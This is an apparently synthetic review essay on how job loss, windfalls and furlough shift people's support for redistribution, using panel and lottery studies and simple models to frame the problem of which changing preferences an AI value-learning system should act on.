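# Aligning AI to Human Preferences That Shift with a Person's Own Fortunes

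## Changing views and the choice facing a system that learns values

A preference for redistribution is how much a person wants government to move income from richer people to poorer ones, or to insure people against losses such as unemployment. Economists and political scientists study these preferences because they bear on taxes, welfare benefits and elections. *Preferences for Redistribution* (Mengel and Weidenholzer, 2023) reviews how researchers measure them and what seems to determine them. A person's preference can change, sometimes after a shock, which is a sudden change in her own circumstances or in the whole economy, such as a layoff, a windfall or a recession. Yotam Margalit's review, *Political responses to economic shocks* (2019), concludes that bad shocks tend to raise support for redistribution and social spending, though often not for long. A change is temporary if it reverses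 once the person's circumstances recover, and lasting if it doesn't.

An AI system meant to act on people's values usually learns them from what people say or choose at a particular time. If a person's answer depends on whether she had a job that month, the system may learn one thing in March and another in October, and someone has to decide which one it should act on.

### Self-interest and fairness

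Self-interest is the simplest reason to want redistribution. Low earners get more out of transfers than they pay in. Workers with insecure jobs gain from unemployment insurance even when their pay is good, because they may need it next year. If self-interest shapes people's views, a person who loses her job should want more redistribution, and a person who comes into money should want less.

A rise in income does not necessarily give a person a self-interested reason to want lower taxes. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, model a voter who values public services as well as her own income after tax. As her income rises, a given tax rate takes more money from her, but each unit of money also matters less to her. Which effect is larger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as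 she gets richer. If it is below 1, a rise in income makes her want lower taxes and fewer services. If it is above 1, she wants higher taxes and more services. Her risk aversion stops mattering only when the tax pays for things she will never use, in which case self-interest always favors lower taxes.

People also care whether an income gap is fair, and many judge that by how the gap arose. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on this in the United States and Norway. Researchers paired workers who had done an online task. In some pairs a lottery decided which worker earned $6 and which earned nothing, and in others the $6 went to the worker who had produced more. A third person, the spectator, then decided whether to leave the earnings alone or redistribute them. Spectators left much more inequality in place when performance, rather than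 a lottery, had decided the earnings. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, was about 20 percentage points higher in the American sample and about 15 points higher in the Norwegian one. Self-interest cannot explain the difference, because the spectators gained nothing either way.

Almås and her co-authors use choices like these to sort people by their view of fairness. Egalitarians think no source of inequality is legitimate. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance and reject inequality that reflects luck. Libertarians accept both kinds, so long as the procedure was fair. The meritocrat's position rests on the idea of earned entitlement, that people have a right to keep what they gained by their own effort.

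*Fairness and Redistribution* (Alesina and Angeletos, 2005) models a society that believes that effort determines income and that people have a right to what their effort earns. That society chooses low taxes, which lead people to work harder, so luck plays a smaller part in who gets rich and the belief comes closer to being true. A society that starts out believing luck determines income can instead settle at high taxes, which discourage effort and make luck matter more. Evidence on what people want from government fits the idea that fairness shapes support for redistribution, at least loosely. Across 60 countries, Almås and colleagues found no clear relation between how unequal a country is and how strongly its people want government to reduce inequality, but they found a strong relation between that demand and how unfair people think the inequality is.

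### Preferences and beliefs

Two meritocrats may disagree about taxes even though they share the same values. One wants high taxes because she thinks the rich were lucky, and the other wants low taxes because he thinks they worked for their money. A person's answer to a pollster depends on both her preferences in the strict sense, meaning what she wants given the facts, and her beliefs about what the facts are.

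A small model makes the problem concrete. Suppose two people have 100 to divide, of which one earned 75 and the other 25. Almås and her co-authors write the satisfaction of the person choosing the division, when sharing costs nothing, as

V = y − β(y − m)² / 2X

where y is her own income, X is the total (here 100), m is the amount she thinks it fair for her to have, and β is the weight she puts on fairness. Setting the derivative to zero gives her preferred income, y = m + X/β: her fair share plus a selfish margin that shrinks as β grows. Let the chooser be the one who earned 75, and let β be 5, so that the margin is 20. If she is a meritocrat who believes that she produced three times as much as the other person, her fair share is 75 and she wants 95. If she believes that they produced the same and she merely got a better price, her fair share is 50 and she wants 70.

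Now suppose an observer sees her move from 70 to 95. She may have changed her mind about who did the work. She may have given up meritocracy for the libertarian view, under which the lucky price is hers to keep. Or she may still think the fair share is 50 but care less about fairness, since a β of about 2.2 also yields 95. The observer cannot tell from the number alone whether the move reflects a new belief, a new principle or selfishness.

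Ordinary survey questions also make it hard to separate preferences from beliefs. Farina and Grimalda (2015) point out that a person who declares low support for redistribution may want little of it, or may think that her country already does more than she would like. In *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024) similarly conclude that most survey measures in research on recessions and other large shocks mix the two, and that different scholars have stressed one or the other. It looks like an inherited preference when the children of immigrants share the outlook of their parents' country of origin, and more like a revised belief about how the world works when a recession changes how much redistribution people want, but the evidence doesn't require either interpretation.

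The $6 experiment avoids the problem because the spectators knew exactly how each pair's earnings were determined. Americans still accepted more inequality than Norwegians did, whether luck or performance had produced it. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. So people differ in their preferences as well as in their beliefs about the facts.

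People are often wrong about the facts, and correcting their mistakes can change what looks like a moral view. Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva (2022), in *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality*, linked a survey of Danes in their late forties to tax records. People at the 20th percentile of income among their co-workers believed, on average, that they were well above the 40th. The researchers told half the respondents their true positions before asking how fair they found income differences, and that half judged inequality more unfair than the others did.

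People can also adopt beliefs that suit their interests, which makes the fairness account harder to distinguish from self-interest. In a laboratory experiment, Valero (2021), in *Redistribution and beliefs about the source of income inequality*, found that people attributed income differences to work when they received a high income and to luck when they received a low one. A laid-off worker who starts to say that success is mostly luck may have learned something about the labour market, or she may equally be justifying her wish for larger benefits.

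### Why rich and poor at one date are not enough

Richer people tend to favour less redistribution than poorer people do, but this does not show that a change in income changes a person's views. O'Grady (2017), in *How do Economic Circumstances Determine Preferences?*, argues from Swiss data that people form stable views mainly through their families and their first years of work. Because left-wing parents tend to be poorer and the children of poor parents often stay poor, family influence would produce a gap between rich and poor even if income never changed anyone's views.

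Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem. A researcher might compare rich and poor people who share an ideology, but as Margalit notes in *Explaining social policy preferences* (2013), ideology can result from material interest. Controlling for ideology may then remove part of the effect under study.

*Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, a study of the top 5% by income and wealth, finds that people who say they made their own way into that group are especially willing to accept inequality, while those who inherited their position have much the same ideas of fairness as the general public. This is some evidence against the theory that being rich is itself what makes people accept inequality. Becoming rich may have changed people's views, or people who already believed in effort may have been more likely to become rich. A comparison made at one point in time can't show which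 explanation is right.

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare a person with her earlier self. Her upbringing and temperament can't explain a change in her views, because they were the same both times. Margalit (2013) followed a national sample of Americans for four years, from before the 2008 financial crisis until after it, and reports that losing a job changed people's views on welfare but that the change mostly faded soon after they found new work. The weakness of a panel is that other things may change along with the job. If the main employer in a town closes, a worker loses her wage and also hears a lot of new talk about who is to blame.

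Lotteries deal with that weakness by making the shock random. Powdthavee and Oswald used a long-running British panel that recorded 541 lottery wins above £500, and found that winners moved towards the Conservatives, more so the larger the win. The panel did not record how often people played, however, so the analysis could only compare larger wins with smaller ones, not winners with players who lost. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) had better data for *Pocketbook Politics*. They used Swedish lottery records to group players who had the same chance at each prize, and a survey that 3,362 people answered between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners were more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. For each $100,000 won, an index of these views moved by 0.044 of a standard deviation (the usual unit for the spread of answers in a population), which is small but statistically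 distinguishable from zero. Winning had no detectable effect on their views on redistribution in general or their belief that hard work brings success.

The Swedish result looks like narrow self-interest, focused on the taxes a winner would herself have to pay. It is also evidence against the idea that people who come into money talk themselves into thinking they deserved it, at least when the money plainly came from a lottery. The long delay may hide larger early effects, and the researchers did find stronger effects among recent winners in an analysis they had not planned in advance. A windfall is also not simply the reverse of a layoff, because a winner learns nothing about how easily she could lose her job or how far unemployment benefits stretch.

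Researchers cannot lay people off at random, so experimenters vary something milder, such as information or a reminder of risk. The Danish researchers did this when they told people their true ranks. The *Journal of Politics* article *Does Job Insecurity Shape Policy Preferences?* describes an experiment in which prompts about labour-market risk made people feel less secure in their own jobs but did not change their support for unemployment insurance, whether they were asked about its level, duration or conditions. This counts somewhat against the claim that insecurity alone drives support for insurance. But a survey prompt is a weak substitute for months without a wage, and evidence about real job loss has to come mainly from panel studies.

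### Value learning and the case of Dana

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI can act on it. This usually produces a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a system and pick the better one. Engineers fit a model that predicts those picks, then use it in place of the people, training the system to produce answers that the model scores highly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing methods assume a single, static reward function, although people's preferences change. In their example, Alice is worried about her health and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget that and order her fast food. Carroll and his co-authors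 model such cases formally and ask whether the assistant should serve her past, present or future preferences.

Alice's two wishes concern only her own dinner. With taxes and benefits, one person pays for what another receives, and the same person may pay in some years and receive in others. For example, a worker named Dana earns 100 a year when she has a job. A scheme taxes earnings at a rate t and pays the proceeds to people who are out of work, as people like Dana are one year in ten. Dana wants t to be 4% while she has a job (her good-times view) and 20% after a layoff (her bad-times view).

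Suppose that the scheme pays out everything it collects, that people out of work have no other income, and that nobody works less because of the tax. Of every ten people like Dana, nine pay 100t each and the tenth receives 900t. At 4%, a worker keeps 96 and a person without work gets 36. At 20%, a worker keeps 80 and a person without work gets 180, which is more than Dana ever earned and more than any sensible insurance scheme would pay. The figures are invented and set far apart to make the arithmetic easy to follow, but the 20% rate also illustrates how people can favor too much insurance after hardship, as well as too little when they are comfortable.

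Dana's reason for moving from 4% to 20% matters, but her two answers alone don't reveal it. If the layoff taught her that finding work takes far longer than she had thought, her bad-times view rests on a fact that her good-times view lacked. If she has only gone from paying into the scheme to drawing on it, each view favours her own finances at the time, and neither is obviously the impartial one. She may also have changed her mind about what people without work deserve, or been influenced by the public mood during a recession.

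In a society of people like Dana, both of her views are held at the same time. In an ordinary year, nine in ten people want 4% and one in ten wants 20%, and they differ only in who is currently out of work. A majority vote gives 4%. An average of everyone's answers gives 5.6%, and rises in a recession as more people lose their jobs. One could also ask what rate they would choose if none of them knew whether she would have a job. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi made this device, known as the veil of ignorance, famous. Which rate should an AI acting on Dana's values aim for, and should it aim for the same rate if it acts for all of them?

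## How losing a job changes support for welfare

Suppose Dana wanted a tax rate of 4% while she was working and 20% after a layoff, and has now found a new job at her old wage. Her two earlier answers don't settle what she will want now. Through a layoff and a return to work, a person's support for welfare could stay the same, rise and then fall back, or rise and stay up.

Each path fits a different theory of where political views come from. If people get their views from their families, their party and their early adult years, a layoff should change little. Someone who has thought welfare wasteful since she was twenty can blame her layoff on a bad employer and still think welfare is wasteful. If people support whatever benefits them financially at the moment, support for welfare should rise when they lose a job and fall when they find another. If people learn from hardship, the rise should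 last, because a laid-off worker finds out how long a job search takes and how little the benefit covers, and she remembers this after she finds a new job.

The match between theories and paths is looser than this, because a self-interested person may also think about next year. It helps to split the change in a person's view while she is out of work into parts:

change = need + risk + fairness

Need is the part of the change that comes from being short of money now, risk is the part that comes from fear of future unemployment, and fairness is the part that comes from a new idea of what people without work deserve. Need disappears when the worker earns a wage again, but she has no particular reason to drop a new idea of fairness. Risk may only partly disappear, because a new job ends the fear of never finding one but may leave the fear of a second layoff, since the newest employee is often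 the first to go. So if her support for welfare returns to its original level, her idea of fairness probably didn't change, and the rise may have come from need or risk. If her support stays higher, she may have changed her principles, or she may still be acting out of self-interest, with a better estimate of her chance of losing work.

### The American panel

In *Explaining social policy preferences*, Margalit reports a panel study that interviewed 6,229 Americans in four waves between July 2007 and March 2011. By good luck, the first wave took place before the financial crisis. Changes can be measured only among the 3,049 people who took part more than once. Participants reported their work situation and their political views. Margalit looked at three kinds of shock: a large drop in household income, a feeling that one's job had become less secure, and the actual loss of a job.

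Job loss had the largest estimated effect. With other characteristics held constant, it raised the chance that a person supported more welfare spending by about 24 percentage points. Losing a quarter of household income had almost no effect on average.

The weak effect of income seems to count against the idea that people want transfers simply because they have become poorer. But self-interest could still explain it, because welfare spending goes mostly to people with no work or very little money. A household whose income drops from $80,000 to $60,000 is worse off but still qualifies for almost none of that spending, so it has no selfish reason to want more. Alternatively, losing a job may frighten people in a way that a pay cut does not. The American figures fit both explanations.

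The effect also differed greatly by party. Job loss raised support by about 40 points among Republicans but only about 4 among Democrats, and support rose among independents too. As a result, the left and right were closer on welfare among laid-off people than among employed people.

A ceiling effect could explain the gap between the parties. If nearly all Democrats already favour more welfare spending, few are left to win over. Margalit checked this by comparing people in the same party who had earlier given the same answer on a five-point scale. Republicans who lost their jobs moved well away from other Republicans, while Democrats who lost their jobs didn't move much from other Democrats, even where they had room to. He concludes that the ceiling accounts for some of the gap at most. He speculates that a Democrat who opposes more welfare spending probably holds that opinion firmly, because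 she has already broken with her party on a central issue, and that she belongs to the party for some other reason. A layoff may therefore not change her opinion. His data can't confirm this explanation.

The 40-point figure is a statistical estimate of how much losing a job changes the odds of supporting more welfare spending, other things being equal. About two thirds of the Republicans who lost their jobs still did not support more spending, as a theory of stable party loyalties would predict. The large average effect therefore comes from a minority of them.

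Margalit used placebo tests, which look for an effect where the theory predicts none, to check whether people who lost their jobs were moving left for some unrelated reason. Losing a job did not change people's views on global warming or cultural values. Those views should also have changed if job losers were moving left in general, or if unhappy people tended to agree with whatever the interviewer proposed. The tests are less useful for ruling out explanations that concern welfare alone, such as local talk about benefits after a plant closes. But average support for welfare fell during the same years, so job losers were at least moving against the national trend.

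When people who had lost a job found work again, most of the increase in their support for welfare spending disappeared, and their views came to resemble those of people who had never lost a job. This drop was more common among voters on the right, whose support had also risen the most. Margalit interprets this as a response to immediate need rather than a change in political outlook.

Finding a new job does not restore everything a person lost. Upward and Wright (2024), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, describe job loss as a sudden, large and long-lasting shock. If re-employed Americans went back to their old opinions before their pay had fully recovered, having a job again must have mattered more to them than the money. This would also fit the weak effect of income losses among people who kept their jobs.

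### The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany and Switzerland

Naumann, Buß and Bähr (2016), in *How unemployment experience affects support for the welfare state*, found a different pattern in a Dutch panel that covered the same international crisis, from 2008 to 2013. Dutch people who lost their jobs also became more supportive of public unemployment benefits, but they did not return to their earlier view when they found new work.

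Naumann and colleagues also found that changes in people's material circumstances did not affect their support for public health care or pensions. These workers seem to have changed their minds about unemployment in particular, since a person who had come to believe that society should look after the unlucky would presumably want it to look after the sick too. Naumann and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest, which is easy to accept for the period without a wage. Once the person is earning again, she pays for unemployment benefits and does not draw them. Self-interest can then explain her continued support only if she now thinks she could need the benefits again, which would make the motive perceived risk rather than present need.

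Swedish evidence agrees with the American, even though the two countries have very different welfare states. Martén's *Demand for Redistribution* (2019) used Sweden's national election studies, which reinterview some people at later elections. People who lost a job became considerably more supportive of redistribution, but their support returned to its initial level as their economic prospects improved. Margalit, discussing an early version of her work, reports that a fall in income made only a marginal difference.

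Naumann, the lead author of the Dutch study, later examined a German panel in *Support for the welfare state over the life course* (2023). He found that job loss had no effect on support for the welfare state, either in the year it happened or in the three years after. He notes that this contradicts most earlier published work. Because he found no initial rise in support, the result cannot be explained by a rise that faded too soon for a yearly comparison to show it lasting.

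O'Grady's long-run Swiss panel is closest to the German result. He found that people mostly keep the same preferences for many years and that only large changes in their circumstances move them. That stability is compatible with a big effect of job loss, because few people lose a job in any one year. If 5% of a population lost their jobs and their support for welfare rose by 24 points, average support would rise by only 1.2 points. A study of only the newly unemployed would find the full 24-point rise. The German result is harder to reconcile with the others, because Naumann looked specifically at people who had lost their jobs.

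### Job loss compared with furlough

In 2020 governments accidentally set up a useful comparison between people who lost their jobs and people who kept their jobs but couldn't work. Lockdowns stopped many people from working, but job retention schemes, better known in Britain as furlough, paid firms to keep them on the payroll. A furloughed waiter and an unemployed one were both at home on a reduced income, but only the furloughed waiter had a job to go back to.

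*COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, Naumann and Marzec, 2025) compares the views of people who lost a job or went on furlough with those of people who kept working. Its best data come from Germany and follow 1,775 people. The data cover each person's work at 19 points between January 2020 and January 2021. At three of those points, people also rated, from 0 to 10, how far the state should be responsible for giving the unemployed a decent standard of living. The researchers grouped people by whether they had worked continuously, lost a job or gone on furlough, and by whether those who had stopped work had returned to it.

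The German analysis uses this equation:

y(i,t) = βX(i,t) + c(i) + f(t) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the answer that person i gives at time t, and X is her work situation. The term c accounts for everything about her that stays the same during the year, such as her upbringing. The term f accounts for anything that affects everyone at once, such as the news of a lockdown, and ε is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is β, the effect of a change in work situation.

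Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman with steady work goes from 6.0 to 6.4 on the scale, while a woman who loses her job goes from 6.5 to 7.5. The common change f is 0.4, so the effect of losing the job is 1.0 minus 0.4, or 0.6. The second woman's more generous starting point doesn't affect this result. The subtraction matters because German workers in general became temporarily more supportive of the unemployed when the pandemic began.

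Zola and colleagues found that people who lost their jobs increased their support by more than this general rise. Support among people on furlough changed about as much as among people who kept working, although furlough had some effect on support for unemployment benefits, though a smaller one than unemployment. In one-time surveys in France, Italy and Britain, people without jobs were also more supportive, and furloughed people did not differ significantly from those at work.

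If lost income were the main cause, furloughed people's support for welfare should have changed nearly as much as unemployed people's. Both groups had need, in terms of the sum above, but need seems to have had little effect. The paper suggests that the change came from the risk of lasting hardship, a new belief about what unemployed people deserve, or getting to know other people without work.

The inference is stronger if the two groups lost similar amounts. In Germany they did at first, because furlough and unemployment benefit both replaced 60% of lost wages, or 67% for people with children, although furlough pay rose after four months and again after six. In Britain, the furlough scheme paid 80% of wages up to £2,500 a month, while unemployment benefit was £84.80 a week. An unemployed British waiter had much more need than a furloughed one, so comparing the two groups in Britain can't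 separate the effect of need from the effect of risk.

Zola and colleagues also tried to measure risk directly, using people's answers in the German surveys about how likely they were to lose their job in the next twelve months. Those whose fear grew also became more supportive of the unemployed, but taking this fear into account did not explain why people who had lost a job differed from the others. This is only weak evidence against the risk explanation, because people who were unemployed at the time did not get the question. The test therefore left out those still looking for work, who had the most to worry about.

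People on temporary and part-time contracts were more likely to lose their jobs outright instead of being furloughed. The German model controls for differences between them and permanent staff that stayed constant through the year, but not for differences in how the two groups reacted to the pandemic. For example, temporary staff may have grown more sympathetic to the unemployed that spring whether or not they lost their own jobs.

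Even with these doubts, the furlough comparison suggests another explanation for the American and Swedish findings. A new job removes the fear of a long spell without work as well as the need for money, so a shift in view that disappears on re-employment could have come from either or both. Furloughed workers mostly escaped that fear, and so did Americans who took a 25% cut in income but stayed employed. Martén ties the Swedish reversal to better economic prospects, which fits fear at least as well as need.

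The explanation based on fear is pieced together from several studies. In one experiment, survey prompts made people feel less secure but did not raise their support for unemployment insurance. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a prompt is much milder than a real layoff. It is also possible that contact with other unemployed people, rather than fear, raised support. Furloughed workers never had to register as unemployed, so they would have missed that contact too.

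### Why the panels disagree about duration

The main results line up as follows.

| Study | Country and period | Opinion measured | After losing a job | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit | United States, 2007–2011 | More welfare spending | Large rise | Fades with new work |
| Naumann and colleagues | Netherlands, 2008–2013 | Public unemployment benefits | Rise | Remains after new work |
| Martén | Sweden, election surveys | Redistribution | Considerable rise | Fades as prospects improve |
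| Naumann | Germany, before and after job loss | Support for the welfare state | No change | No change over three years |
| Zola and colleagues | Germany, 2020–2021 | State responsibility for the unemployed | Rise | Follow-up ends within a year |

The results may differ because the studies asked about different opinions, as the column of opinions shows. Researchers found a lasting change when they asked about unemployment benefits, and temporary changes when they asked about welfare spending or redistribution more broadly. A worker who has been unemployed might still believe that the benefit is too small to live on, but lose her wider enthusiasm for redistribution once she is paying tax again. All three results would then be correct. The Dutch figures for health care and pensions support this explanation, since they show how narrow the change was. Question wording is a weaker explanation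 for the German panel, in which job loss didn't change opinions. Americans and Swedes also answered broad questions, and job loss changed their answers a good deal.

The country may matter, because a layoff costs a household less where the state or a partner's earnings replace more of the lost income. In *Insurance against risk?*, Bedük, Fasang and colleagues (2025) estimated that household income fell by 17% in the first year in the United Kingdom and by 5 to 6% in Denmark, Finland and Germany. But Germans who lost jobs in the pandemic did change their minds, even though so small a loss might give them little reason to. And if losing income has little effect on people's views anyway, a smaller loss can't explain much. Margalit thought the close match between Sweden and the United States counted against a large role for national welfare systems.

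Cavaille and Neundorf (2015) argue that people are more likely to connect their own hardship with a policy when political leaders are openly fighting about redistribution, and they found support for this in a British panel. If the main parties agree about benefits, a laid-off worker may never hear anyone argue that losing her job is a reason to vote for higher benefits. Because politics can change faster than benefit rules, job loss could have a large effect in one decade and none in another within the same country. This might help explain the two German results.

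Cavaille and Neundorf also compared 24 European countries and found that poorer people were more likely than richer people to support redistribution where leaders disagreed more about it. This finding compares people with different incomes, who may have differed from the start, as discussed earlier. Their argument would also need some adjustment for the United States. Republicans moved most, and they moved towards the other party's position, so people can't be adopting only the arguments they hear from their own side.

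Studies could disagree because of when they interviewed people, even if people everywhere behaved identically. Suppose support rises by 24 points after a layoff, and the increase halves every six months once the person has a new job. Researchers who interviewed people six months into their new jobs would find a 12-point increase and report that half the change had lasted, while researchers who interviewed them after two years would find 1.5 points and report that it had gone. The American waves were about 15 months apart on average, and Swedish elections come every three or four years, so both panels would tend to interview people well after they had returned to work. Timing could explain the Dutch result only if many of the re-employed there had been back at work only briefly. Sorting them by the number of months since they found a job would test this.

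Long gaps between interviews also hide some layoffs. A person who loses her job in February and finds another in August may look continuously employed to an interviewer who sees her every other January. If losing the job raised her support for welfare, she raises the average of the group recorded as keeping their jobs, and the effect of job loss looks smaller than it is. Simple before-and-after comparisons also don't show when a worker first knew she would lose her job. Someone who saw the layoff coming may have changed her mind before it happened, which is one reason Alt, Barfort and Lassen (2018) concentrate on unanticipated shocks in *The Effect of Income and Unemployment Shocks on Political Preferences*.

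The most serious problem may be the small number of people involved. Take a panel of 3,000 people in which 5% lose their jobs, and suppose that 60 of those 150 find work and answer the survey again. If about half of the 60 support more welfare spending, the standard error of that share is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

which gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A remaining increase of 10 points, which is over 40% of the American effect, would be statistically indistinguishable from no increase at all. Splitting the group by party makes things worse. With 25 re-employed Republicans, the margin is about 20 points. Comparing each person with her earlier self usually narrows these margins, but it can't make a few dozen people into a large sample. In the German pandemic data, about 6% of men and a similar share of women lost a job, or roughly 110 of the 1,775 people, and the researchers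 had to divide them again by whether they had returned to work.

With so few cases, a researcher can easily find that re-employed people do not differ significantly either from people who never lost a job or from people who are still unemployed. Which finding the researcher reports in the summary may then depend on which comparison they had in mind. This does not refute the Dutch result, but it is a reason not to conclude firmly that the effect fades in one country and lasts in the other.

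People who find new work also tend to have more marketable skills than those who stay unemployed, and may have had less reason to worry throughout. If software takes over a worker's entire occupation, she might never find a comparable job, so the reversal among re-employed Americans is a poor guide to what she will think about welfare after five years.

The change in support for welfare in general seems more likely to be temporary, since the American and Swedish panels agree on this despite the differences between the two countries. A lasting change in views on unemployment benefits is still quite possible. The Dutch panel is the best evidence for it, and the other panels might well have missed it because their questions were broader.

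### Party ties and left-right identity

A person can change her view of benefits without changing how she votes. In an earlier version of the Swedish paper, Martén (2017) reports that losing a job altered what people thought of the political parties but did not make them more likely to vote for the left. The same people's support for redistribution had risen considerably.

The American results are consistent with this. Laid-off Republicans moved towards Democrats on welfare, but job losers' views on global warming and cultural values did not change. American parties differ sharply on those subjects, so someone who was changing sides would probably have begun to change her mind about them too. This is only indirect evidence about party loyalty, because a person can switch parties over one issue. It is stronger evidence against a change in left-right identity, a person's general sense of belonging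 to one side, because that sense usually covers many issues.

A vote is harder to change than an opinion about benefits, partly because a voter has to choose a whole package. A Republican who wants better unemployment insurance may still want lower business taxes and conservative judges, and she can't vote on each separately. Elections are also infrequent. If they come every four years and a person is out of work for six months, there is a one in eight chance that an election falls in that period. By the next election, most laid-off people may have found work and gone back to their old opinion of welfare.

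Votes are therefore a poor record of this kind of change. Someone who estimated Dana's view of unemployment benefits from her votes could easily get the same figure before, during and after her layoff, even though her view had changed.

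## Why unexpected losses change views more than expected ones

When Dana is laid off, she loses her wage and may also learn something about her risk of unemployment. If she had thought her job was safe, she now has reason to think she underestimated that risk. If she had known for months that the firm was closing, she learns nothing new from the layoff. On this learning account, people change their minds about unemployment benefits when they learn something new about their own risk, so a loss changes their views only to the extent that it surprises them. Economists reason the same way about household spending. A family that finds out in spring that its income will fall in autumn should start cutting back in spring.

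### The size and timing of the change

In the tax scheme described earlier, Dana pays a rate t on earnings of 100 while she works, and the tax pays her a benefit when she doesn't. Say that she values income by its logarithm, which means that a 10% raise is worth as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor. Let q be her estimate of the chance that she will be out of work in any given year. In work she keeps 100(1 − t), and out of work her benefit is proportional to t. The fixed amounts don't affect her choice, so she maximises

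(1 − q) ln(1 − t) + q ln t

The best rate is the one at which q/t = (1 − q)/(1 − t), which gives t = q, so her preferred tax rate equals her estimate of her risk. If she went from expecting to be out of work one year in 25 to expecting it one year in five, her preferred rate could therefore rise from 4% to 20% without any change in her values. If she used the true figure for people like her, one year in ten, she would choose 10% and have 90 to live on whether she worked or not. The model leaves out need because it describes someone who looks many years ahead and gives no special weight to the current year.

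A simple model treats Dana's estimate as a running count of years and losses. She starts as if she had seen 0.2 losses in 5 years, or 4%. The five years are notional and represent everything she has learned about her trade; a larger number would mean she was surer of her estimate. One year with a layoff makes the count 1.2 losses in 6 years, or 20%. Five more years in work make it 1.2 in 11, or 10.9%. She would need 24 years of unbroken work after the layoff to get back to 4%, however sure she was at the start. So if a person learns this way, a layoff affects her view long after she stops needing the benefit, even though her principles stay the same.

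A year without a layoff would also have changed Dana's estimate, but only from 4% to 3.3%. Bad news raises it by 16 points and good news lowers it by two thirds of a point, but she thought good news was 24 times as likely, so her expected change is zero. If she had expected to raise her estimate, she would have raised it already.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when she sees the layoff coming. Assume that the tax rate under discussion would start next year, so that she has no stake in this year's benefits. In January she hears a rumour that the firm will close, and gives it an even chance. She will end the year at 20% if it closes and at 3.3% if it doesn't, so her best estimate in January is already halfway between, at 11.7%. If the firm does close, she moves another 8.3 points. Had she been 90% sure in January, she would have gone to 18.3% at once and moved only 1.7 points on the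 day. In general the change after the layoff is

16.7 × (1 − p) points

where p is the chance she gave it beforehand. If she was certain, all of the change comes before the layoff and none after.

### Expected and unexpected unemployment in Denmark

Few surveys ask people how likely they think they are to lose their jobs before it happens. Alt and colleagues used one from Denmark that surveyed about 6,000 people a year from 2010 to 2013. Each January, respondents answered questions about politics and gave the percentage chance that they would experience unemployment in the coming year. Official registers then recorded how much of that year they actually spent unemployed.

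The analysis estimates an effect for people whose time in unemployment went up, and lets that effect vary with the chance they had given beforehand. When the researchers compared people with themselves in other years, the result for support for the unemployed was

effect = 0.092 − 0.113p

on a three-point scale. Among people who had seen no risk at all, unemployment raised support by 0.092, which is as if nine in every hundred of them had moved up one step. At even odds the effect was about 0.036, and among people who had been certain it was slightly below zero. The learning account predicts this shape, with a second number about equal to the first.

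The second number is less certain. Its standard error is 0.066, so it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it is in some of the comparisons between different people. The evidence that unexpected unemployment changes views is therefore stronger than the evidence that expected unemployment doesn't. A placebo test gives some reassurance that people who were about to lose their jobs unexpectedly were not already changing their minds. When the researchers replaced people's later views with the ones they had held before the year began, the effects disappeared.

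Unemployment, expected or not, made no detectable difference to views on the broader question of whether government should raise the living standards of the poor, so the change was as narrow as the one in the Dutch panel. However, Danes who became unemployed unexpectedly were about 8 or 9 percentage points less likely to intend to vote for the governing parties. This effect shrank to zero among those who had been certain they would become unemployed. Denmark switched from a centre-right to a centre-left government in 2011, so the researchers could distinguish voting against the government from voting for the left, and they found no general move to the left. These voting results compare different people rather than the same person over time.

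Alt and colleagues revised the paper in February 2018 and kept the main results, but they still list it as an unpublished manuscript.

People who expect to lose their jobs may need less help when it happens, because they have had time to save and their partners have had time to look for work. It is therefore hard to tell whether their views change less because they are less surprised or because they are less in need. The same problem arises when comparing people with and without unemployment insurance. In Denmark, joining an unemployment insurance fund is voluntary, and about 85% of people in the labour market belong to one. Unexpected unemployment raised support for the unemployed three to four times as much among the uninsured as among the insured. Many of the uninsured had put their risk of unemployment at zero, so losing their jobs was a bigger surprise, but they also had less to live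 on.

The researchers could also no longer detect the effect a year later. Dana would still be at 17.1% after a year back in work, with 13 of her 16 points left. Perhaps the Danes thought their new employers were safer than their old ones, so the old layoff had little bearing on their future. The study may also have been too small to detect what remained of a modest effect. But if the effect really did fade that quickly, and generally does, counting up past losses can't explain why.

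### News without a loss

A cleaner test of learning would use people who get the news but keep their jobs. Alt, Jensen and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Diffusing Political Concerns*. They used Danish registers to map people's family members, recent co-workers and former classmates, then looked at layoffs among friends of friends, whom a respondent could know of only through somebody else. To reduce the chance that a local slump was affecting everyone at once, they left out contacts who lived too near and compared respondents in the same parish and line of work.

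As more of these distant contacts lost their jobs, respondents thought national unemployment was higher and their own jobs were less safe. They also supported unemployment insurance more. When the share of contacts who had recently become unemployed rose by 3 percentage points, the probability of voting for the left rose by about 3 percentage points.

Respondents took all the layoffs into account when they judged the national unemployment rate, but their sense of their own risk and their views on insurance responded mainly to layoffs in their own industry or occupation. A nurse who hears that welders are losing their jobs learns something about unemployment in Denmark but very little about her own prospects. If people were reacting out of general sympathy or gloom, layoffs among welders should have affected her views nearly as much as layoffs among nurses. The researchers couldn't observe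 the conversations, so they had to infer that news of layoffs travelled through them.

People also spend their own money in response to such news. Christensen (2025), in *Mitigating Tough Times*, used Danish population records to study people who received signals of unemployment risk more or less at random. Those who received the signals felt less secure and were more likely to buy supplementary unemployment insurance. Buying insurance is not a view about taxes, but it is harder to dismiss than an answer given to an interviewer. The finding also weighs against the null result of the survey prompts described earlier.

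### When a loss moves people to the right

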